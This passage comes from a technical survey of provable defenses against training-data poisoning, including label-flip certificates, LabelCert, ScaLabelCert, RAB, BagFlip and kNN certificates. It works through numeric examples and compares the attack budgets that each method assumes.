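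Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, use the same idea for ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty. They focus more on biased or mistaken labels than on attackers. In their example, a company trains a model on its employees' salaries and uses it to set new hires' pay. The labels are amounts of money, so a prediction counts as robust if it stays within a chosen tolerance.

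The user specifies how wrong each label could be and how many labels, k, could be wrong at once. If the company may have underpaid women, the user can allow each woman's salary to be up to $2,000 too low and treat the men's salaries as correct. The algorithm multiplies each label's largest permitted error by its weight in the prediction and adds up the k largest effects. In one example, raising a single salary by $10,000 moves another person's predicted pay from $85,720 to $90,956, well outside a tolerance of $1,000. Increasing k one label at a time gives the smallest number of wrong labels that can push a prediction outside the tolerance. The method also gives exact certificates against label flips when the labels are 0 and 1.

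Computing new weights for every test input takes time, so Meyer and colleagues also offer a faster method that computes once how far each regression coefficient could move and checks every test input against those ranges. This method is sound but not exact, because the same few wrong labels cannot push all the coefficients to their extremes at once.

With more than two classes, the defender runs the greedy count once for each rival of the winning class. Changing the label of a training example with positive weight w from the winner to the rival narrows the gap between them by 2w, and changing it from a third class to the rival narrows the gap by w. An example from a third class is therefore a better target than one from the winning class if its weight is more than twice as large. The radius is the smallest count over all rivals, minus one.

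This procedure only requires each rival to overtake the original winner, so a third class might end up ahead of both. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves that this does not affect the result. If a third class wins, the prediction has still changed, and the count for that class is no larger than the rival's.

### What label noise adds to a vote of 21

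We can compare the two smoothing bounds with the exact answer on the constructed kNN vote from earlier, in which 18 of the 21 neighbors are labeled "spam" and 3 are labeled "legitimate". Its true radius is 7 label flips.

Now the defender applies randomized smoothing over labels to this classifier, flipping each label with probability q, taking the majority of the 21 noisy labels, and predicting the class that wins most often. The smoothed classifier makes the same predictions as the plain vote. Pair each of the three legitimate labels with a spam label. Noise flips both labels in a pair with the same probability, so the pairs favor neither class. The other 15 labels are all spam, and each stays spam with probability 1−q, which is more than one half, so spam wins more often than not. The same reasoning applies to any split of the 21 votes, before or after an attack, so the smoothed classifier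 also has a true radius of 7.

The smoothing certificates use only the losing share, the probability that the noisy majority is "legitimate". The majority becomes "legitimate" when noise flips at least eight more spam labels than legitimate ones. For four noise levels, the table gives the losing share and the number of flips that each bound certifies.

| Flip probability q | Losing share | Simple bound | Tight bound |
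|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹² | 2 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 4.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 | 6 |
| 0.00001 | 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3 | 7 |

All eight radii are sound and describe the same predictions. Someone comparing models by such radii could easily mistake a difference in q for a difference in robustness.

At q = 0.1, the tight bound certifies only three flips because a more fragile learner could have produced the same vote share. For example, a learner could return "legitimate" only when four particular labels all come out as "legitimate". Noise causes this with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so this learner returns "spam" even more often than the 21 neighbors do. But if an attacker flips those four labels, the learner returns "legitimate" with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the prediction changes. Someone who knows only the vote share cannot rule out this learner, so they cannot certify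 four flips.

With less noise, the defender can use the vote share to rule out more of these learners. At q = 0.00001, a learner that depends on seven labels in this way would have a losing share of 10⁻³⁵, larger than the 21 votes' losing share of 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶. The defender can therefore rule it out and certify seven flips.

The tight bound reaches the true radius of seven flips only when q is very small. At low noise, nearly all of the losing share comes from lists in which exactly eight of the 18 spam labels have changed. There are 43,758 ways to choose the eight, so the losing share is about 43,758 × q⁸. Certifying seven flips requires a losing share of at most about ½q⁷, so q can be at most 1/87,516, or about 0.0000114. The simple bound approaches four flips as q shrinks but never reaches four. More noise doesn't help, because as q approaches one half, the simple bound certifies one flip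 and the tight bound two.

The same reasoning applies to any deterministic learner. If a prediction takes at least m flips to change and N different sets of m flips would do it, the losing share at very low noise is about Nqᵐ. The tight bound then certifies m − 1 flips, which is the exact radius, once q is small enough, roughly below 1/(2N). But the defender would have to know a losing share like 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. At q = 0.00001, 10,000 sampled votes would certify no flips. For the 21 votes, the defender can calculate the losing share with a formula, but only by knowing how the classifier counts the votes, which already gives the exact radius.

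When the defender knows the structure of a vote, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and weakens the certificate. Much the same is true of the linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which predicts from the average noisy score. If the weights add up to one, that average reaches ½ exactly when the ordinary score does. Every noise level then gives the same predictions as plain ridge regression, and the greedy count certifies them exactly.

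Smoothing is more useful for learners such as decision trees and ordinary neural networks, where finding the label flips that change a prediction requires retraining. One flipped label can make such a learner produce a quite different model. A majority vote over many training runs with noisy labels may be more stable than any single run, and it can be certified without knowing how the learner works.

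### LabelCert: exact certificates for wide networks

Neural networks are not linear smoothers in general, because training adapts them to the labels. In the limit of infinite width, however, a fixed kernel describes the whole course of training. This kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly small changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs for two inputs, averaged over random starting parameters.

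An infinitely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss, which penalizes predictions that are wrong or only barely right, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) with this kernel. An SVM is a classical classifier. With the labels written as +1 and −1, its score is

α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + αₙyₙQₙ,

where Qᵢ is the kernel value between the test input and training example i, and the sign of the score gives the class. Training chooses each αᵢ between 0 and a constant C. Examples that the SVM classifies comfortably get an αᵢ of 0 and have no influence, while those on the wrong side of the boundary get the full value C.

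The αᵢ depend on the labels, so flipping one label can change the influence of every other example. This makes a greedy count unreliable. LabelCert, the method of *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, therefore includes training in the attacker's optimization problem. The attacker looks for labels that give the score the wrong sign after training finds the best αᵢ for those labels.

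SVM training is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions completely. LabelCert replaces the training step with these conditions, which leaves a single optimization problem containing products of variables, such as αᵢ times a label. Because a label takes only two values and αᵢ lies in a known range, linear constraints can express each product exactly.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle if it is small. It has three binary variables for each training label, one for the attacker's choice and two for whether αᵢ is at 0 or at C. If the worst score the solver finds still has the original sign, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solver returns labels that change the prediction.

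An earlier paper, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), uses the same link to SVMs to certify robustness against attackers who alter input features. Its certificate is sound but not exact. Because features are continuous, the program contains products of two continuous variables, which linear constraints can only approximate.

The LabelCert experiments used small sets of labels. On two-class citation networks with 20 labeled nodes, certifying one prediction took from a few seconds to a few minutes. On one dataset, with one label flipped, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust graph network, 52.8% for another graph network, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that does not use the links between papers. The graph networks ranked differently on other datasets.

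The exact method also worked on Citeseer, a citation network with six classes, using 20 labels per class and taking between one and 30 minutes per prediction. Flipping one of the 120 labels reduced the accuracy of a standard graph network from 66% to 10.7%. Because the certificate is exact, 10.7% is the network's real accuracy, in the infinite-width limit, against an attacker who picks the worst flip for each node.

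A faster version for several classes treats each class as a separate two-class problem and lets the attacker choose different flips in each. This makes the attacker stronger than a real one, so the certificate is no longer exact, but on Citeseer its results were identical to the exact version's or lower by less than one percentage point. On Cora-ML, a network with seven classes, the exact version was too slow, while the faster one averaged about 20 minutes per prediction.

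Estimates of the problem size LabelCert can handle differ. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* puts the limit at a few hundred training points. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, put it at 20 to 40 labels and two classes, which is stricter than the Citeseer experiment suggests.

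Gosch and colleagues also compared LabelCert with a method that divides the labels among separately trained models and combines their predictions by vote. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, when the attacker could flip 5% of the labels, LabelCert certified 68.7% of the predictions as correct and robust, and the voting method certified 66.5%. When the attacker could flip 10%, LabelCert certified 32.6% and the voting method certified 36.2%. The voting method can certify more predictions even though its certificate is not exact, because the two methods certify different classifiers. An exact certificate shows all the robustness its classifier has, but a looser certificate can prove more robustness if its classifier is more robust.

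### ScaLabelCert: back to a weighted vote

ScaLabelCert, from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoids the integer program by choosing the constant C so small that training no longer depends on the labels. SVM training minimizes

−(α₁ + … + αₙ) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼQᵢⱼ,

where Qᵢⱼ is the kernel value between training examples i and j. The slope of this expression in αᵢ is Σⱼ αⱼyᵢyⱼQᵢⱼ − 1. No αⱼ exceeds C, so the sum is at most C times the total of the absolute kernel values |Qᵢⱼ| over all j. If that product is at most 1 for every training example, the slope is never positive, and raising αᵢ never makes the result worse. Every αᵢ then ends up at C, whatever the labels are.

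For example, if each of 1,000 training examples has kernel values that average 0.5 in absolute value, the total is 500 and C can be at most 0.002.

When all αᵢ are equal, the score is C times the sum of yᵢQᵢ, and C does not affect its sign. The SVM is then a linear smoother whose weights are the kernel values, so the greedy count is exact. For K classes, sorting takes on the order of K × n log n steps, while LabelCert's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels. The ScaLabelCert paper notes that such a classifier is a weighted nearest-neighbor vote, in which each training example's vote is weighted by its similarity to the test input.

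The method also covers infinitely wide networks trained with a squared loss and a penalty of strength λ. These are equivalent to kernel regression, which is a linear smoother for every λ, so C is not involved. But computing the weights requires the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, or 2.5 billion values for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The kernel regression experiments with a single model trained on all the data therefore used only the 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens.

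The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 label flips comes from the version with a small C. The network takes SimCLR features as input and has one very wide hidden layer without a nonlinear activation. Its kernel is essentially the inner product of two feature vectors, so adding up the kernel values for a class amounts to comparing the test image with the average of that class's 5,000 training images. One wrong label barely changes this average, which probably explains much of the robustness. The result concerns a simple linear classifier on good features, although the theory also covers deeper networks.

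A small C could reduce accuracy, since it prevents the SVM from giving difficult examples more weight. In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, accuracy was constant for all C below the threshold, as the theory predicts. The paper describes this accuracy as competitive with that at larger values of C.

### The infinite-width condition

Both methods are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w neurons, its output differs from that of the kernel classifier by at most a constant times ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The factor ln w/√w is 0.22 for 1,000 neurons and 0.014 for a million.

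Nobody has worked out the constant, because research on the neural tangent kernel has mostly focused on showing that the difference vanishes. A defender therefore cannot tell from the theory whether a particular network is wide enough. If the difference were known, a prediction whose worst-case score exceeds zero by more than that amount would still have a sound certificate, though no longer an exact one.

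The kernel is also fixed before training, whereas networks of ordinary width usually change their internal features as they learn. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, SimCLR had already learned the features without labels, so little of the learning took place in the part that ScaLabelCert certifies.

Existing certificates for finite networks are either loose or limited to tiny problems. A method by Sosnin and colleagues tracks how far poisoned labels could push each parameter at each training step and adds up the worst cases. The ScaLabelCert paper compared this method with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using the same SimCLR features for both. Sosnin's method certified a linear layer trained for two epochs, and its certified accuracy was well below ScaLabelCert's at every setting tested. Some of the difference may come from the classifiers, which were similar but not identical. Encoding every training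 step in an integer program, as in the last section, gives exact answers for a finite model, but only for very small datasets and attacks.

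## Adding noise to inputs and training subsets

The label certificates in the previous sections do not protect against an attacker who edits a training image or the text of an email, as in a backdoor attack. Randomized smoothing extends to this attacker because training a model and then predicting with it is a function of the training inputs as well as the labels, and a defender can add noise to both.

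### RAB: Gaussian noise on every training input

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the features of every training example and train a model on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise and take the majority vote. The proof is the one for noisy test images, applied to all the training inputs at once. With two classes, the prediction does not change as long as

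√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₘ‖²) < σΦ⁻¹(p),

where δᵢ is the trigger that the attacker added to the i-th of m training examples and ‖δᵢ‖ is its length. If every trigger has the same length, the left side is that length times √m.

Suppose 1,000 models trained with σ = 0.5 all agree. At 99.9% confidence the vote share p is at least 0.9931, so the right side is 1.23. The guarantee then covers a trigger of length 0.1 in up to 151 training examples, but a trigger of length 1 in only one example. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a trigger that turns one black pixel white has length 1.

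The guarantee compares two models on the same test input, trigger included. One model was trained on data with the planted triggers and the other on data without them. Both datasets contain any false labels the attacker attached, so the certificate does not cover the damage these labels do on their own. Weber and colleagues note that their method can still be vulnerable to label flips.

The models train only on noisy inputs, so they do badly on a clean test input. Weber and colleagues therefore add noise, generated from a hash of the trained model's file, to the test input too. Each model adds the same noise to every test input, so the noise is a fixed part of the model and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

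In their main experiments, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training images, about 60 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The triggers had length 0.1 and changed one pixel, four pixels or, faintly, the whole image. They counted only test images on which the attack had succeeded against an undefended network, and certified 23% to 25% of these on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 9% to 16% on ImageNette. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than four percentage points.

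### An exact vote share for smoothed nearest neighbors

For a kNN classifier, the defender can calculate the vote share under this noise instead of estimating it. The algorithm sorts distances from the test input into bands, 200 of them in the experiments, and a fixed ranking of the training examples decides ties within a band. It then works as follows:

1. For each training example, compute the probability that the noise puts it in each band. The squared distance to the noisy example, divided by σ², follows a known distribution (the noncentral chi-squared), which depends only on the number of features and the original distance.
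2. Choose one example and one band, and suppose that this example lies in that band and is the k-th nearest neighbor, the last one with a vote.
3. For each class, compute the probability that exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on of its other examples are closer. The algorithm goes through the examples one at a time and updates these probabilities with each.
4. For every possible split of the k votes, multiply the probabilities for all the classes together, then multiply by the probability that the chosen example is in the chosen band.
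5. Repeat this for every example and band, and add up the results for all the splits that a class wins. The total is that class's vote share.

We can multiply the probabilities because the noise moves each example independently, and add them because only one example can be the k-th nearest at a time.

Suppose k is 3 and the chosen example is a spam email that lands in the chosen band with probability 0.3. Three other spam emails are closer with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and two legitimate emails are closer with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. Exactly one of the three spam emails is closer with probability 0.49, and exactly one of the two legitimate emails is closer with probability 0.42. A 2 to 1 vote for spam therefore adds 0.3 × 0.49 × 0.42 ≈ 0.0617 to spam's vote share. A 3 to 0 vote requires exactly two closer spam emails and no closer legitimate emails, so it adds 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.54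 ≈ 0.0227, for a total of 0.0844.

Calculating the vote share exactly removes the limit that sampling puts on the total length that can be certified. At σ = 0.5, a vote of 1,000 sampled models cannot certify more than 1.23. With k = 3, the exact calculation took 2.5 seconds per test input, two to three times faster than the sampling method for networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10.

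The number of steps grows with the square of the training set's size and with k^(K+2), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and the k = 5,000 that Jia and colleagues used, k^(K+2) alone exceeds 10⁴⁴, so the algorithm is practical only for small k.

The smoothed vote and the plain kNN vote protect against different attackers. A plain vote of three neighbors can certify against at most one changed example, even if that example changes completely. The smoothed vote's guarantee holds when the total length of the changes is small enough, so it can cover an attacker who adds a faint trigger to every training email. It gives no guarantee if the attacker rewrites one email from scratch or flips its label.

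Weber and colleagues tested the algorithm on Spambase, which has 4,601 emails described by 57 features each. Ordinary accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 98.7% without noise. Certified accuracy on successfully attacked emails was 36.4%, 33.3% and 41.7% for the three triggers. These figures equal 4 of 11, 4 of 12 and 5 of 12, so each may be based on about a dozen emails. On the raw pixels of MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was below 2%, because distances between raw images don't predict their class well.

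### BagFlip: random subsets and random flips

In RAB, every poisoned example enters every training run, so the noise has to cover all of them at once. Bagging avoids this because each model trains on only a small random sample of the data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a certificate from the sampling alone, by treating every sample that contains a poisoned example as controlled by the attacker. Bagging gives no protection against a trigger on the test input, because every model receives that input.

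*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines sampling with noise. One example in the paper is an attacker who adds a particular line of code to harmless programs in a malware detector's training data. If the detector learns to associate the line with harmless programs, the attacker can later add it to malware to evade detection. The certificate covers an attacker who changes up to a given number of training examples, up to s features in each of them, and up to s features of the test input. A training example's label counts as one of its features if labels are also at risk.

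To train one model, the defender draws b examples at random, with replacement, then changes each feature with a fixed probability to another of its possible values. If the attacker can change labels, the defender adds noise to them in the same way. The test input gets the same kind of noise, and the final prediction is the majority vote of many such models. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had earlier proposed adding noise to features, labels and the test input, but without sampling. Zhang and colleagues call that method's certificates practically ineffective.

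A small case shows why the combination helps. A training set has two images of one black-or-white pixel each, and the attacker changes the pixel of one image. Each model trains on one randomly drawn image, and noise flips its pixel with probability 0.2. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability before the attack | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets the other image | 0.5 | 0.5 |
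| It gets the attacked image, showing the original color | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| It gets the attacked image, showing the attacker's color | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the winning class has a vote share of 0.85. In the worst case, the learner puts as much of the losing share of 0.15 as it can where the attack raises the probability most. The last row can hold 0.1, which the attack raises to 0.4. The remaining 0.05 goes in the first row, where the attack doesn't change it. The losing share rises to 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the prediction is safe.

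Neither defense could certify this prediction alone. With only sampling, the attack could add the full 0.5 to the losing share, raising it from 0.15 to 0.65. With only noise, the attack could multiply the share by four, to 0.6.

In realistic cases there are too many outcomes to list, so Zhang and colleagues group them by how many poisoned examples are in the sample and by how many more features agree with the original data than with the attacker's version. The attack multiplies the probability of every outcome in a group by the same factor, as in the bound for label noise. Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip does at least as well as earlier certified methods when the test input is untouched, and better when the attacker also changes it.

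### Four attack budgets in one framework

BagFlip works with discrete features and measures an attack by the number of features changed. Rose and Oprea cover many more kinds of noise and attack with one calculation. Their attacker has four separate budgets:

- the number of training examples the attacker may change,
- the distance by which the attacker may move the input of each one,
- whether the attacker may also change its label,
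- the distance by which the attacker may move the test input.

The defender draws a random sample of the training data, adds noise to its inputs and labels, and adds noise to the test input, but may skip any of these steps. Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the budgets. Randomized smoothing over labels allows label changes but no changes to the training or test inputs, while plain bagging lets training inputs change by any amount but doesn't let the test input change. The budgets trade off against each other, so Rose and Oprea describe a prediction's robustness by all the combinations of budgets it withstands rather than by a single radius.

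The calculation uses a family of f-divergences, measures of the difference between two distributions that include the KL divergence. The most useful members are the hockey-stick divergences. For a number c of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence D_c is the smallest number such that any event with probability P before the attack has probability at most cP + D_c after it. With two classes, the losing class's share can therefore rise to at most c(1−p) + D_c, and the prediction is safe if this is below one half for at least one c. For a single label flip at q = 0.1, D₉ is zero, which reproduces the factor of nine in the tight bound for label noise.

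Sampling makes D_c harder to calculate because the number of possible samples is huge. For example, there are about 10⁴¹¹ ways to draw 100 examples from the 13,007 in MNIST 1/7. But the inequality holds for each sample, so it also holds on average, with D_c replaced by its average over the samples. A sample's D_c depends only on how many poisoned examples the sample contains, so the samples fall into 101 groups, one for each number from 0 to 100. The number of poisoned examples in a sample follows a binomial distribution, which gives the weight of each group.

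Suppose an attacker alters 65 of the 13,007 images (0.5%), each by a perturbation of length 1, and the defender uses samples of 100 images and Gaussian noise with σ = 1. About 60.6% of the samples contain no altered image, 30.4% contain one and 7.6% contain two. The attack cannot change the probability of any event in the first group, and it can change it by at most 0.383 in the second and 0.520 in the third. The average bound over all samples, including those with three or more altered images, is 0.165. With c = 1, a vote share above 0.665 therefore certifies the prediction. Other values of c can lower this threshold.

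| Defense | Test input | Vote share that certifies the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the full training set (RAB) | unchanged | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Samples of 100, no noise | unchanged | 0.894 |
| Samples of 100 and noise | unchanged | 0.665 |
| Samples of 100 and noise | altered by length 1 | 0.947 |

No feasible number of trained models could establish the vote share in the first row. A few thousand models could establish the other thresholds if models trained on 100 noisy images agree often enough.

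Rose and Oprea prove that their calculation gives the same certificates as BagFlip's, and show that both can understate the classifier's robustness. The average over samples is exact for a learner that also receives a list of which examples the defender drew. Real learners receive only the noisy examples, so the worst-case learner has less information to use.

The new framework has two practical advantages over BagFlip. The amount of computation it needs depends on how many features the attacker may change, not on the total number of features. It also allows different noise for features and labels. BagFlip requires features and labels to have the same number of possible values, so it cannot certify label changes for black-and-white images of the ten digits, where each pixel has two possible values and each label has ten.

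### When noise beats sampling alone

Feature noise helped only against small changes. On MNIST, with only the training inputs under attack, Gaussian noise certified substantially more poisoned examples than plain bagging when each change had length at most 1. At length 2 the two methods were almost equal. Turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2, while the 5-by-5 white square that Jia and colleagues used as a trigger has length 5 on a black background. Plain bagging was always more accurate when no data was poisoned.

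Against an attacker who changes both inputs and labels, Rose and Oprea used label noise that kept the true label with probability 0.9, together with Gaussian noise on the inputs. This beat plain bagging on two tasks, MNIST 1/7 and a version of CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and birds.

The certified radius of 3.5% on MNIST 1/7, about 455 images, came from heavy noise and models trained on 30 images each. Plain bagging with samples of that size cannot certify more than 297 poisoned images, or 2.3%, even if every model agrees, because with more poisoned images than that, over half of the samples contain at least one. The comparison used the same sample size for both methods, but smaller samples would have raised the limit for plain bagging.

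Rose and Oprea say label noise lowers accuracy so much because the label is the learner's only indication of an image's class. For all ten digits they also used samples of 30 images, about three per digit, and the noise mislabels three of the 30 on average. The noise also protects less with ten classes. A flipped label in a sample can then shift the vote by up to 0.89, compared with 0.8 with two classes and 1 without label noise.

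These experiments do not isolate the effect of label noise, because they compared plain bagging against label and feature noise added together. They also tested only one level of label noise. The linear classifiers of Rosenfeld and colleagues did best against 100 flips with about 1.2% label noise on both ten-class datasets, roughly an eighth of the level used here. Less label noise might therefore have worked better on the ten-class tasks, although a different kind of model could need a different level.

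Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB on MNIST 1/7 against backdoor attacks with correct labels. The attacker could make a change of length 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the new method kept over 45% at 2%, or 260 images. RAB could not have done much better with these settings, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models at σ = 1 certifies a total length of only 2.96, which covers at most eight altered images. To cover 260 images, RAB would need a noise level proportional to √260 ≈ 16, which would destroy the images. In the new method, a sample of 100 images contains two of the 260 on average, so the factor is only √2 ≈ 1.4.

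The 45% is still a weak guarantee in absolute terms, since it is below the roughly 50% of a constant classifier.

The method requires training many models, 10,000 for each configuration on the MNIST tasks and 1,000 on the CIFAR-10 tasks, where the networks are larger. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, 1,000 unanimous votes guarantee a vote share of only 0.982 once the permitted error is divided among all test images and classes, compared with 0.998 for 10,000 votes. A provider who retrains a spam filter weekly would have to train a new set of models each time. Rose and Oprea suggest looking for learners whose vote share can be computed directly with a formula, as it can for the linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues and the smoothed kNN of Weber and colleagues.

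## The attacker each certificate assumes

Two certificates with the same radius can cover different attacks. A radius of 50 may mean 50 flipped labels, 50 altered training examples or 50 inserted ones. Each proof also treats some part of the training procedure as fixed, such as the features or the number of neighbors, and the guarantee can fail if the attacker influences that part.

### How changes add up

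| Method | What the attacker may change | Test input may change too | How changes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing over labels, LabelCert, ScaLabelCert | Labels | No | Each flip counts once |
| kNN and rNN theorem | Whole examples | No | Each rewritten, inserted or deleted example counts once |
| kNN check by Li and colleagues | Insertions only | No | Each inserted example counts once |
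| Bagging | Whole examples | No | Each rewritten, inserted or deleted example counts once |
| Partition aggregation | Whole examples | No | Insertions and deletions count once, a rewritten example twice |
| Partition aggregation that splits the data without using labels | Labels | No | Each flip counts once |
| Gaussian noise on training inputs (RAB) | Training inputs | No | Total length of all changes |
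| Sampling combined with noise (BagFlip, Rose and Oprea) | Training inputs, optionally labels | Yes | Number of changed examples, size of the change in each, size of the change to the test input |

"No" in the third column means that the certificate compares two training sets on the same test input. An image with a trigger can still have a certificate, but the certificate applies only to the image with the trigger in it.

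The kNN theorem and partition aggregation both allow arbitrary changes to whole examples, but they measure the size of an attack differently. Suppose the poisoned data contains i examples that the clean data lacks, and the clean data contains d examples that the poisoned data lacks. For kNN, Jia and colleagues use the larger of i and d, while partition aggregation uses i + d. Partition aggregation assigns each example to a model by the example's content, so a rewritten email may move from one model's training data to another's, which can corrupt two votes.

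If an attacker rewrites three emails, deletes two and inserts four, the poisoned data has seven new emails and is missing five of the original ones. This counts as seven changes under the kNN theorem and 12 under partition aggregation.

A rewritten example counts as one change for the kNN certificate but as two, a deletion and an insertion, for the partition certificate. A kNN radius of e therefore also holds for e changes in the partition count, but a partition radius of R holds for only R/2 changes, rounded down, in the kNN count. For example, a partition radius of 101 covers 101 insertions but only 50 rewritten examples.

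Label flips are a special case of poisoning because a defender can split the training data without looking at the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* sorts the training inputs and divides the sorted list among the models. A flipped example stays with the same model, so one flip changes at most one vote.

A certified radius for label flips can't be converted into one for insertions. For a spam filter, the kind of certificate needed depends on how the provider collects data. A user who falsely reports a message as "not spam" flips a label if the message would be in the training data anyway. If the filter learns only from reported messages, the same report inserts a new example, which a label-flip certificate doesn't cover.

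The defender also has to decide how many changes to allow for. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes a spam filter whose owner inspects part of the data by hand and estimates that up to 2% of the labels are wrong. With 10,000 training emails, that is 200 flips. The estimate needs a margin for sampling error. If the owner checks 500 random emails and finds ten wrong labels, the true rate could still be about 3.4% at 95% confidence, or 340 flips.

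### Features the attacker cannot touch

Linear classifiers and nearest-neighbor votes usually work on features that a separate program extracts, and both proofs treat this extractor as fixed. If someone has tampered with it, the certificate is still correct, because it compares two training sets under the same extractor. But the extractor could give a particular spam message features like those of legitimate messages, whichever training set the defender uses. For this reason, Jia and colleagues avoided pretrained features in their main tests.

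The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot change the data used to train the feature extractor. Rosenfeld and colleagues classified handwritten ones and sevens using features from a network trained on the labels of the other eight digits. The certified radius counts only label flips among the ones and sevens, so the guarantee assumes that all the other labels are correct.

Label flips can't change features learned without labels, since the attacker leaves the inputs alone. But the kNN theorem lets the attacker rewrite training inputs, and its proof that one change affects at most one vote requires the features of all other examples to stay fixed. If the extractor learns from those inputs, one poisoned image could slightly change the features of every other image and reorder the neighbors of many test inputs. Even rescaling each feature by its average over the training set can do this.

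In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) compared features that depend on poisoned labels with features that don't. They studied an attack that flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, and searched for the false labels by checking how many of each image's nearest neighbors carry a different label. They then measured how often a flipped image looks more suspicious than a correctly labeled one, where guessing gives 0.5. With dogs as the attacked class and cats as the target, they got 0.546 on features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, 0.967 on features from DINOv2, which never saw those labels, and 0.995 on features from the first network retrained on clean labels. Training on the poisoned labels had moved the flipped images close to other images of their false class, so a vote among neighbors in those features would largely confirm the false labels.

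### Poisoning the choice of k

The kNN theorem takes k as given, but people often choose k by cross-validation. They hide part of the training data, classify it using the rest, and keep the value of k that gives the fewest mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a poisoned example can influence this choice even if it is far from the test input.

In their illustration, stars and triangles stand for two classes, and the poisoned example is not among the test input's three nearest neighbors. Its presence changes the best k from 3 to 5, which changes the prediction from star to triangle. They therefore call the approach of Jia and colleagues unsound, because it considers only poisoned examples close to the test input.

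The illustration shows how the attack works, but it doesn't contradict any certificate. Triangles can win among five neighbors only if at most two are stars, so the original vote was 2 to 1. The theorem gives that vote a radius of 0.

A slightly larger example does contradict a certificate. Suppose a defender is choosing between k = 3 and k = 7 for a nearest-neighbor spam filter. The three emails nearest to a new message are all spam, and the next four are all legitimate. With k = 3 the vote is 3 to 0, which has a certified radius of 1. The defender classifies each training email using all the others and counts 40 errors with k = 3 and 41 with k = 7, so the defender chooses k = 3.

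Now the attacker inserts one spam message labeled "legitimate", far from the new message but close to two other spam emails whose three-neighbor votes were 2 to 1 for spam. It replaces a spam neighbor of each, so both votes become 2 to 1 for legitimate, while their seven-neighbor votes stay correct. The inserted message also counts as an error for both values of k. The totals are now 43 errors for k = 3 and 42 for k = 7, so the defender switches to k = 7. The new message is then classified as legitimate by 4 votes to 3, so one insertion changes a prediction that had a radius of 1.

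Li and colleagues (2023) built a method that covers the choice of k as well as the vote. It looks for up to n training examples whose removal would change the prediction, because the attacker may have inserted them. It has three steps:

1. For every candidate k, repeat the authors' 2022 check, which removes n winning votes from the k + n nearest examples. If the same class wins before and after the removals for every candidate, the prediction is certified, and the defender doesn't need to repeat the cross-validation.
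2. Otherwise, find the smallest number of nearby removals that could change the vote for each candidate k. The search can skip every set of removals that falls short of this number for all candidates.
3. For each remaining set, remove it, choose k again and repeat the prediction. To save time, reuse the earlier cross-validation and recompute only the examples that may have lost a relevant neighbor.

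If the third step finds a set that changes the prediction, the method outputs that set as proof that the prediction is fragile. If the step checks every set without finding one, the method certifies the prediction. If it reaches the 30-minute time limit, the result is "unknown".

In the experiments, k could be anything from 1 to a tenth of the training set. The table gives the results for the three largest datasets.

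| Dataset | Insertions allowed | Certified | Shown to be fragile | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter (distorted images of printed capital letters) | 190 (1%) | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0% |
| MNIST | 180 (0.3%) | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 (0.3%) | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the authors' earlier method had already certified the same 36% of predictions, and the theorem of Jia and colleagues 10%, so the gain over the earlier method is showing that the other predictions can change. This took 558 seconds per test input on average, while the other two methods took about one second. The results don't separate predictions that fail because k changes from those that fail with k fixed, and they list no case in which the search overturned a prediction that the theorem had certified, so it is unclear how often the choice of k matters in practice.

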